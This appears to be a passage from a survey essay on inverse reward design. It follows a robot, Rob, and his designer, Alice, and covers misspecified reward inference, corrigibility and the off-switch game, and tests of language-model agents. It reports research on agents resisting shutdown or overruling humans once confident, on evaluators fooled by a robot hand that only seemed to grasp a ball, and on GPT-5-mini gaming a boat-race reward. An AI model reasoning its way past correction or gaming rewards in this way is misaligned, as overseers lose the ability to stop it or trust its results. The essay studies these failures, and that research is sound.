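With these narrow priors, a robot ignores apples and sponges, which it would steer around if it were very unsure about everything unfamiliar. In simulation, a version that used only the language model's labels, without correcting the poorly taught features, learned faster than the standard approach but more slowly than the full method. Merker and colleagues conclude that much of their gain comes from removing misleading evidence about those features.

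But if the language model wrongly judges lava irrelevant, Rob will drive over it. Suppose the well-taught weights have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the model calls lava irrelevant in all ten answers, lava's weight gets the same standard deviation, so a value below −0.5 is more than five standard deviations below the mean. An agent that plans for the worst of ten samples will almost never draw such a value, so it will cross the lava to avoid a detour worth −0.5.

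A divided vote helps little. If six answers are "irrelevant" and four are "relevant", the standard deviation grows only from 0.10 to 0.13, and Rob still crosses almost every time.

The prompt makes this error more likely for rare or puzzling hazards. It instructs the model to call a feature relevant only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to choose "irrelevant" when in doubt. That rule is sensible for an apple on a table, but it also calls for "irrelevant" when Rob's perception system reports "unknown category 17", because the relevance of such a reading is in doubt.

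The prompts in the experiments also contained strong hints. They mentioned a utensil "with a sharp, pointed tip", a fragile coffee cup at risk of slipping and a live cat near a knife. Somebody had already noticed and described these dangers, whereas Alice's original problem was that she hadn't noticed the lava.

Even when the language model labels lava as relevant, the method does not use the fact that lava is bad, because the label means only that lava's weight may differ from zero. A designer could also ask the language model for the weight's sign and size, but would then need to know how reliable those estimates are.

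The filter's value depends on how bad the hazards are. Suppose Rob meets 1,000 unfamiliar features, and a detour around any of them has a reward of −0.5. Ten are hazards, with a reward of −50 for crossing each one, and the rest are harmless. If he avoids them all, he makes 990 needless detours and loses 495 in reward. Now suppose a language model clears 90% of the harmless features but also 5% of the hazards. Rob makes 99 needless detours and crosses half a hazard on average, so he loses about 74 in total. If crossing a hazard has a reward of −5,000 instead, he loses about 2,550 with the same filter and would do better to avoid everything.

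Language models could also help at an earlier step, by listing the features. Merker and colleagues note that a model can produce this list from a description of the task. The model might include lava even if Alice had forgotten it. Rob would still need a way to detect lava before he could use the new feature.

### Forbidden until approved

Rob could also skip estimating the lava weight and treat every change that Alice did not mention as forbidden until she approves it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) combine this default with a minimax-regret rule for asking about side effects. The rule chooses the question that minimizes Rob's largest possible regret, where regret is how much less reward he earns than he could have if he had known all of Alice's answers in advance.

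Suppose a shortcut across lava would save Rob 5 compared with the approved route, and a shortcut across a bed of petals would save him 3. He may ask one question:

| Question | Largest regret if Alice says yes | Largest regret if Alice says no | Largest regret overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| May I cross the lava? | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| May I cross the petals? | 2 | 5 | 5 |

If Rob asks about the lava and Alice forbids it, he takes the approved route and may miss a permitted shortcut worth 3. If he asks about the petals instead and she forbids them, he may miss one worth 5. He therefore asks about the lava, because the possible loss is smaller. Rob can follow this rule without estimating the probability that lava is dangerous. The rule also solves the earlier problem of the robot crossing without asking.

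The default is equivalent to giving every unmentioned change an extremely low weight. Ellis and colleagues used a milder version of this rule, which gave highly uncertain terrain the lowest allowed weight.

Shah and colleagues tested two related methods that don't require asking anyone questions. One penalises any difference between the current features and those in the initial state. The other, called relative reachability, penalises the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Both methods protected the vase, even when it was in the distant position where the robot using their own method broke it.

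They also prevented changes that Alice wanted. In one task, the toy train would stop unless the robot put in a new battery, but the instruction mentioned only the purple door. Both methods treated changing the battery as a side effect and let the train stop. In the task with the moving train, the first method even broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in the same location.

Neither penalty is certain to keep Rob off lava. Driving across lava may not change the lava. Relative reachability would penalise the crossing if Rob's model predicted that lava would destroy him, since he could then reach nothing else. But he has never encountered lava, so his model doesn't predict this. The other penalty would apply while he was on lava if he had a lava indicator, but it would also apply on grass if he had started on dirt.

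A designer could instead forbid all contact with unapproved terrain. This would keep Rob off any lava he recognises as unfamiliar, but he would have to ask or take a detour whenever he met a new surface. It would not keep him off lava that his classifier labels "dirt", because he already has permission to cross dirt.

Shah and colleagues explain that inaction is an attractive default because people have already arranged the initial state to suit themselves, so a robot is more likely to spoil it by acting than by doing nothing. This reason is weaker in a place that nobody has arranged or where something is already going wrong.

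### Whose judgement about lava?

Alice's proxy contains no information about the lava weight, so any reason to prefer one of these priors for lava must come from somewhere else.

An ignorance prior reflects the choices of whoever set its bounds and decided which quantity to be neutral about. A prior from other tasks carries over the preferences of earlier experts, and the state of a room reflects the preferences of the people who used it. A language model's output depends on what people have written about lava and on the wording of the prompt. A forbidden-by-default rule reflects its developer's view that an unwanted change is worse than a delay. Many of these judgements may be better than no guidance from Alice, but if she disagrees with them, Rob can't learn that from her proxy.

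## When does the approach fail?

If Rob is wrong about Alice's training map, how she chose her proxy, or which rewards she might have, he can be confident in a posterior that is wrong. Cautious planning then won't help, because it relies on uncertainty he doesn't have, and a better lava detector may not help either.

### A false entry in the training map

Rob runs Alice's proxy on his own copy of her training map to find out what it would have made him do there. Suppose his copy shows a lava cell on the straight route where the real map had dirt. Her proxy ignores lava, so on his copy it leads him straight across the cell, and Rob concludes that she saw him cross lava and accepted it. In the earlier example with one lava cell and a detour, this error lowers the probability of a lava weight of −1 from 0.33 to 0.04. An agent that plans for the worst of 10 samples then takes the detour 32% of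 the time instead of 98%. If three maps contain the same error, it takes the detour about 0.2% of the time.

The opposite mistake usually does less damage. If the real map had lava and Alice penalised it, but Rob's copy shows only dirt, he ignores her penalty and goes back to his prior. If Rob is unsure whether a feature was on the map, leaving it out is therefore usually safer than including it.

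The best remedy is for Alice to save her test maps along with the proxy. Rob can then see what was on the maps, but not what Alice noticed. A large simulator might contain puddles that she never looked at, and Rob would treat every route through a puddle as one she had approved.

Rob can also be wrong about how the training world behaves. Suppose Alice's tests show that she would give up at most 1 unit of reward to keep him off a certain ledge. If Rob believes that he slips off it 10% of the time, he infers that a fall is worth −10. If he actually slips 1% of the time, a fall is worth −100. On a later map, he must choose between a ledge from which he falls half the time and a detour worth −20. He takes the ledge because he expects −5, but its true value is −50.

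Her behaviour in training reveals only the probability of a fall multiplied by its penalty. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if the learner has the wrong probabilities for an action's outcomes, the reward it infers is not guaranteed to have the same best policies as the true one. The theorem covers any model in which behaviour depends only on the average reward of each action, however that reward is divided among the possible outcomes. A similar theorem holds for errors about how heavily a person discounts future rewards.

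These theorems describe the worst case over a very wide set of rewards. Lavaland's rewards depend only on terrain, so Rob has fewer ways to misattribute a penalty and would probably make smaller errors there.

### Designers who err in one direction

In the 2017 designer model, Alice's mistakes are random. A low β makes her choices noisier but does not push them towards any particular kind of reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list systematic errors and experiments on human designers as future work.

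Suppose Alice is impatient during tests and favours proxies that finish quickly. Her true weight for dirt is −0.1 per cell, but her choices look like those of someone with a weight of −0.3. A detour of five extra dirt cells then has a reward of −0.5 under her true weight and −1.5 in Rob's estimate. With the true dirt weight and a uniform lava prior from −1 to 1, the worst-of-10 agent should take that detour 94% of the time. Rob never takes it, because no lava weight in his prior is as low as −1.5. Alice's impatience makes him less willing to detour around lava, even though it gave him no information about lava. More test maps would only make him more confident in the wrong dirt weight.

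Research on how much such errors matter has focused on inverse reinforcement learning, where people demonstrate behaviour instead of writing rewards. That work is still relevant because one of the two approximations in the 2017 paper treats the proxy as a set of demonstrations.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared a learner that knew in what way the person it was watching was irrational with one that always assumed the person was noisily rational. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the irrationality, both in randomly generated problems and in a simulated driving task. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away. A learner that assumes they can see both concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good.

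Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the assumed model of human behaviour is nearly correct. They measure the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. This negative result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, there is a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two rewards under consideration.

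The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. A single steering angle out of infinitely many has almost no effect on the divergence, but it has a large effect on a learner that sees only those angles. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice. Their positive result rules this case out by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters θ change, with a curvature of at least c. Then

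$$E\left[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where θ* is the true reward, θ̃ is the inferred one, and D is the average divergence between the person and the model in the states the person visits. Halving the model's error halves the bound. Hong and colleagues also tested simulated biases in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and derived a further bias from real human demonstrations. Where their assumption was likely to hold, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward.

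The bound doesn't apply when the map has no lava. Changing the lava weight then changes no action's probability, so the curvature in that direction is zero and no positive c satisfies the assumption. Hong and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the data identify a unique reward.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give exact conditions under which the inferred reward stays within a chosen error. They are more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues, and conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. The two results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues' bound holds only under an extra assumption about how people behave.

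The most promising reply is to make Rob uncertain about the designer model too, as in the mushroom simulations, where a listener that inferred the speaker's foresight avoided the worst mistakes. Rob might consider that Alice could be either patient or impatient. But he can only account for biases on his list, and Hong and colleagues cite earlier work which found it difficult to learn people's biases without prior knowledge of them. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, an essay introducing a series of such results, argues that any reward-learning method rests on assumptions about ethics and psychology that will be partly wrong. On this view, we should trust a method only if moderate errors in those assumptions cause no more than moderate harm.

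### Fuel and flame

Suppose Alice's training map has some cells with spilled fuel and others with a small flame, but none with both. Her proxy shows that fuel is worth −0.2, because it is slippery, and a flame −0.5, because it is hot. On the test map, one cell has both. A linear reward gives it

$$-0.2 - 0.5 = -0.7$$

Every reward in Rob's posterior gives the cell with burning fuel a value of −0.7, so its worst case is also −0.7. If a detour is worth −1, he drives through the fuel. He knows both features and has measured both weights correctly. The cell does not mislead his sensors, unlike a hazard that merely resembles familiar terrain.

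His set of rewards has no term for the combination. We can add one by multiplying the two features:

$$r = w_1\,\text{fuel} + w_2\,\text{flame} + w_3\,(\text{fuel} \times \text{flame})$$

The product is zero on every training cell, so it is an unseen feature and w₃ keeps its prior. If that prior is uniform from −1 to 1, Rob takes the detour when at least one of his 10 samples of w₃ is below −0.3, which happens 98.7% of the time.

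Liu and colleagues describe the linear form as a common simplification that makes rewards easier to infer and explain. Adding products of features keeps the reward linear in its weights, so the inference still works, but the list of weights soon becomes very long. With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, and most of them may never occur in training. Somebody has to decide which ones to include.

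Products within a cell also miss dangers that unfold over time. If Rob drives through fuel and reaches a flame 10 steps later with fuel still on the tyres, no single cell contains both the fuel and the flame. Feature counts do not record the order of events, so driving through the flame first would earn the same reward. Liu and colleagues mention reward machines, which spell out the logic of a reward. A reward machine could penalise entering a flame only after driving through fuel, but its designer would have to think of that rule or include it among the possibilities that Rob considers.

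Another remedy is to test combinations of features on purpose. *CRED* (2026) chooses the environment for each question it asks a person, because the layout determines which routes are possible and which features can appear. It searches over settings such as terrain types and obstacle positions to find environments where the person's answer should be most informative. Rob could use this method to show Alice a cell with both fuel and flame.

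He would look for that cell only if his rewards already included the product. With the purely linear reward, he is sure of the cell's value, so he expects to learn nothing by asking about it. Environment design can help him learn the weight of a combination he already suspects. A random mixture of objects might also reveal a combination he hadn't suspected.

### When every route is unfamiliar

Adding hundreds of product terms creates the opposite problem, because nearly every cell then contains something new. If each cell has an independent 1% chance of containing an unseen feature, a 30-cell route avoids all such features 74% of the time. If the chance is 10% per cell, the route avoids them only 4% of the time.

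Rob then has to choose between unfamiliar routes, and his caution doesn't reliably lead him to the safer one. Suppose one route crosses a single lava cell whose true weight is −50. Another crosses three cells of harmless petals and is otherwise the same. Rob can detect both features but has seen neither in training, and he gives each weight a uniform prior from −1 to 1. The lowest of 10 samples averages −0.82, so his average score is −0.82 for the lava route and −2.45 for the petal route. He chooses the lava route at least 98% of the time.

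When every unseen feature has the same prior, the worst-case rule mostly amounts to counting the unfamiliar cells on a route. This works tolerably well when some route has no unfamiliar cells, because that route has the lowest count. The Lavaland test maps usually had such a route.

Now suppose Rob is standing on a cleared patch of dirt, and snow covers everything between him and a target worth +10. He compares each plan with staying where he is. Each cell of snow scores −0.82, so he will cross up to 12 cells to reach the target and will stay put if it is further away. The limit is the same whether the snow is harmless or hides a ravine.

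Staying put works for a delivery robot on a quiet path, but not for a car in the middle of a motorway. The correlation-based method by Liu and colleagues doesn't help here either, because it would give every plan the same infinite penalty.

When a single cause makes everything unfamiliar, one question may be enough. If Alice tells Rob how she feels about snow, he can use the answer for every snowy cell. But if he encounters a thousand unrelated new features, he would need an answer about each one, or a prior that distinguishes harmless features, such as petals, from dangerous ones, such as lava.

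### More options than Alice can consider

A more capable Rob detects more features and can reach more places, so more of his plans involve something Alice never tested. A strong planner also searches these plans for the highest-scoring ones, and some will score well by chance.

Suppose Rob can reach 1,000 kinds of unseen terrain, each with a uniform prior from −1 to 1, and draws 10 samples. For about 56 of them, no sample falls below −0.5, so he would cross them rather than take our usual detour. For about one, all 10 samples are positive, and he would go out of his way to drive over it. A weaker robot might never find that terrain. Drawing many more samples removes these accidents, but then Rob treats all 1,000 kinds as about equally bad and gives up whatever good his extra abilities could have done.

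*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that fixed objectives become dangerous when agents pursue them competently. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted, let alone cause serious harm. A superintelligent agent pursuing a slightly wrong objective could cause far more harm. The paper measures how much information the proxy contains about the true reward, and argues that a safe objective would need an impractically large amount. Under the paper's conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

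The argument probably applies to a risk-neutral Rob. Once he finishes learning, he maximises the average reward over his posterior, which is a fixed objective built from the limited information Alice supplied. Inverse reward design makes better use of that information but does not add to it.

Alice may also be unable to judge the plans he shows her. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies people who understand less of what happens than the agent does. It discusses an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators approved of videos in which the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle the hand seemed to be holding it. If the agent knows what the evaluators believed, it can treat their approval as approval of grasping.

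In their model, a person has a set of concepts ω, each with a reward R(ω). The true value of a trajectory ξ depends on how strongly each concept is present, λ_ω(ξ). The person's feedback on an observation o depends on how strongly they believe it is present, ε_ω(o):

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R(\omega), \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \varepsilon_\omega(o)\, R(\omega)$$

Lang and Forré prove that the feedback determines the true values if the person's beliefs, taken over all observations, span every mix of concepts that can occur in the environment. If Alice never believes that she is looking at lava, ε for lava is zero in every observation. Her feedback then gives no information about R for lava, however many videos she rates, and a training map without lava leaves the same gap.

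The agent does not need to know the human's exact concepts. A richer set of concepts is enough if a linear translation turns it into the human's set in a way that fits her beliefs. Lang and Forré propose adapting large pretrained models to supply such a set, but their paper is theoretical and does not test the idea.

Their model also suggests the best reply to the worry about capable agents, which is that Alice may care about lava only because of its effects. Suppose her training map contained potholes, and her proxy showed how much she dislikes damage to Rob. If Rob understands heat, he can predict that lava will destroy him and judge it by the weight on damage. Lava would then no longer be an unseen feature that matters in its own right. Greater understanding can therefore make less of Rob's behaviour depend on the prior, provided that his rewards are about consequences and training revealed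 how Alice values them.

### An agent with nothing left to learn

If all else fails, Alice can try to switch Rob off. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down, and some hoped that uncertainty about the reward would be enough to make agents corrigible.

The hope comes from the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell analysed in 2017. Rob can act at once, switch himself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and let Alice decide. Suppose the action is worth +1 or −1 to her, and Rob is 60% sure that it is worth +1. Acting at once has an expected reward of 0.2. If he proposes the action, a rational Alice allows it only when it is worth +1, so the expected reward is 0.6. Rob leaves the decision to Alice because she knows what the action is worth and he doesn't.

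This advantage shrinks as he learns. At 99% certainty, acting earns 0.98 and proposing earns 0.99. Now suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, and Rob thinks the action is good with probability p. He compares

$$\text{acting: } 2p - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{proposing: } (1-e)\,p - e\,(1-p) = p - e$$

Acting is better than deferring when Rob's confidence, p, is greater than 1 − e, where e is Alice's error rate. If Alice is right 90% of the time, Rob stops deferring once he is more than 90% sure.

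That would be harmless if his certainty were justified, but the earlier lava prior runs only from −0.4 to 0.4, so he is certain that crossing beats the usual detour even if the true weight is −50. When Alice shouts at him to stop, he can only conclude that she has made a mistake. Her protests can lower his estimate to −0.4, but no further.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, calls the general difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to consult people while it can still learn from them. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it plans for the average of the goals it still considers possible, and people's objections no longer affect its plans. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and reports a short exchange about it between Yudkowsky and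 Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

The argument also covers agents that are still learning. When people try to shut down such an agent, it can infer that its current plan is wrong. It could let them, but by its own standards it does better to resist, keep studying them and later act on what it has learned. It can foresee this from the start, so its present uncertainty gives it no lasting reason to accept shutdown.

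Russell objects that an agent could be certain of a very bad goal only if its designers gave every acceptable goal a probability of zero. With a broad prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If the prior excluded the exact true reward but included one that secured 99.9% of its value, people would probably still be far better off than without the agent. He adds that the agent has no reason to bypass its off switch unless it already knows what people will decide or its action is guaranteed to be harmless.

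Yudkowsky replies that an agent stops learning well before it is certain, once further evidence is not worth gathering. He expects that, under any rule for learning human values that anyone can now write down, the average reward at that point will be far from what people want. Even a perfect rule would not produce an agent that accepted correction, though nobody would need to switch that agent off.

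The disagreement therefore depends on whether the agent's final beliefs can be badly wrong and stay wrong despite evidence. In inverse reward design they can, as the narrow lava prior and the burning fuel show. Russell is right that a broader set of rewards would fix these cases. But his 99.9% condition is harder to guarantee, because a reward close to the true one can still lead to very different behaviour. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments magnify small differences between rewards, so they could not bound the loss in performance without knowing the environment in advance.

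Carey (2017) modeled this worry with small games in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games. In each game, the agent has a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses the sign of one term in its reward. Its preferred action also has an independent 50% chance of being disastrous. Both happen 5% of the time, and the human then loses 50. This lowers the human's expected reward by 2.5, and the human can gain at most 2, so no human strategy has a positive expected reward.

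An off switch does not help if the agent decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty agent expects to gain by carrying on. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the human can reach an average of 0.9, but only if the agent cannot avoid the situation in which the switch operates. When Carey added a way to avoid that situation, the faulty agent used it. A large bonus for shutting down made even the sound agent switch itself off. Compensating the agent for exactly what it expected to lose worked if avoiding the switch left it slightly worse off, but failed if avoiding the switch left it slightly better off.

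In another of Carey's examples, the agent's concepts are too coarse. It obeys the human for a trial period, checks that it can predict the human's choices, and then acts alone. Because it treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, it predicts the human perfectly, passes the test, and then always performs the bad one. Rob would make this mistake if he used one label for dirt and lava.

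Carey concludes that the off switch should depend on a small, simple module whose code people can verify, so that it works even when the prior or the reward is wrong. The rest of the agent must also have no incentive to remove or evade that module.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds more ways deference can fail when the model of the reward is correct. In a game with many rounds, an agent told to switch off may instead wait and propose something else in the next round. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "off" fixes this. People also make more mistakes about long plans, which gives the agent more reason to overrule them. The agent could ask only about small steps, but a household robot that asked permission before touching each cup would be useless. The essay notes that agents that fail in these ways mostly pause or become cautious, and seldom carry out the plan the human rejected.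 One commenter replies that a wrong model of the human is the more serious danger, since an agent that knew exactly how people err could allow for their mistakes.

Other researchers make deference part of the goal instead of deriving it from uncertainty. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to construct goals that give an agent no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi ranks deference and keeping the off switch available above the task reward, and claims guarantees for a version of the off-switch game in which neither side sees everything. If such a design worked, Rob would stop when Alice shouted, even if he was certain she was wrong, but the design would not help if Alice failed to recognise the danger.

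### How far have the tests gone?

Most tests of inverse reward design and closely related methods took place in small simulated worlds. The last three rows of this table list methods that share an idea with inverse reward design but do not start from a written reward.

| Work | Where it was tested | What the agent learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Lavaland grids | one written reward |
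| Mindermann and colleagues | flight booking and a 10×10 grid | choices between rewards |
| Liampas | 12×12 grids | choices between rewards |
| He and Dragan | a simulated car changing lanes | rewards revised over several rounds |
| Ellis and colleagues | a simulated ground vehicle | demonstrations |
| Javed and colleagues | a simulated robot arm, among other tasks | comparisons |
| Merker and colleagues | a real robot arm | demonstrations |

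The simulated car test is the largest of these tests to use written rewards, and it involved no new kinds of object. The real arm learned about features that people had taught badly, and all of those features were on its list from the start.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a use of inverse reward design with a current language-model agent. The nearest work, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), studies the same problem without applying the method. Çağatan and Zhao turned nine grid worlds for safety research into text and gave them to four language models released in 2025. The prompts described the grid and the available moves but not the goal, the reward or the dangers.

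One of these worlds tests how an agent copes with lava when the layout changes. The best achievable score is about 40, but the four models averaged between −55 and −7. Çağatan and Zhao found that the models correctly read the letter L as lava. In one run, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, went round the lava and reached the goal. In another, it recognised the danger, unlike Rob, but misjudged its position and moved up while directly below a lava cell.

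In other worlds in the set, the visible reward differs from a hidden measure of what the designer wants. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two cells to collect points instead of completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the visible reward. The models' scores rose, but their performance on the hidden measure did not improve and sometimes fell. Language-model agents still need a way to treat a written reward as incomplete.

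Two recent systems address problems related to inverse reward design. *RDA* has an agent write a reward that fits an instruction, which is the problem that inverse reward design inverts. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use language models to infer a reward as readable program code, but from expert demonstrations rather than from a reward the designer wrote. They tested *GRACE* on simulated robots, simple grid tasks and AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks.

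Applying inverse reward design to a language-model agent would run into two known difficulties. Planning with each alternative proxy was already a bottleneck in Lavaland, and for a language model each proxy could require a separate training run. The agent would also need a record of what its training tasks contained, but a developer who used millions of documents and simulated tasks could hardly list everything missing from them.
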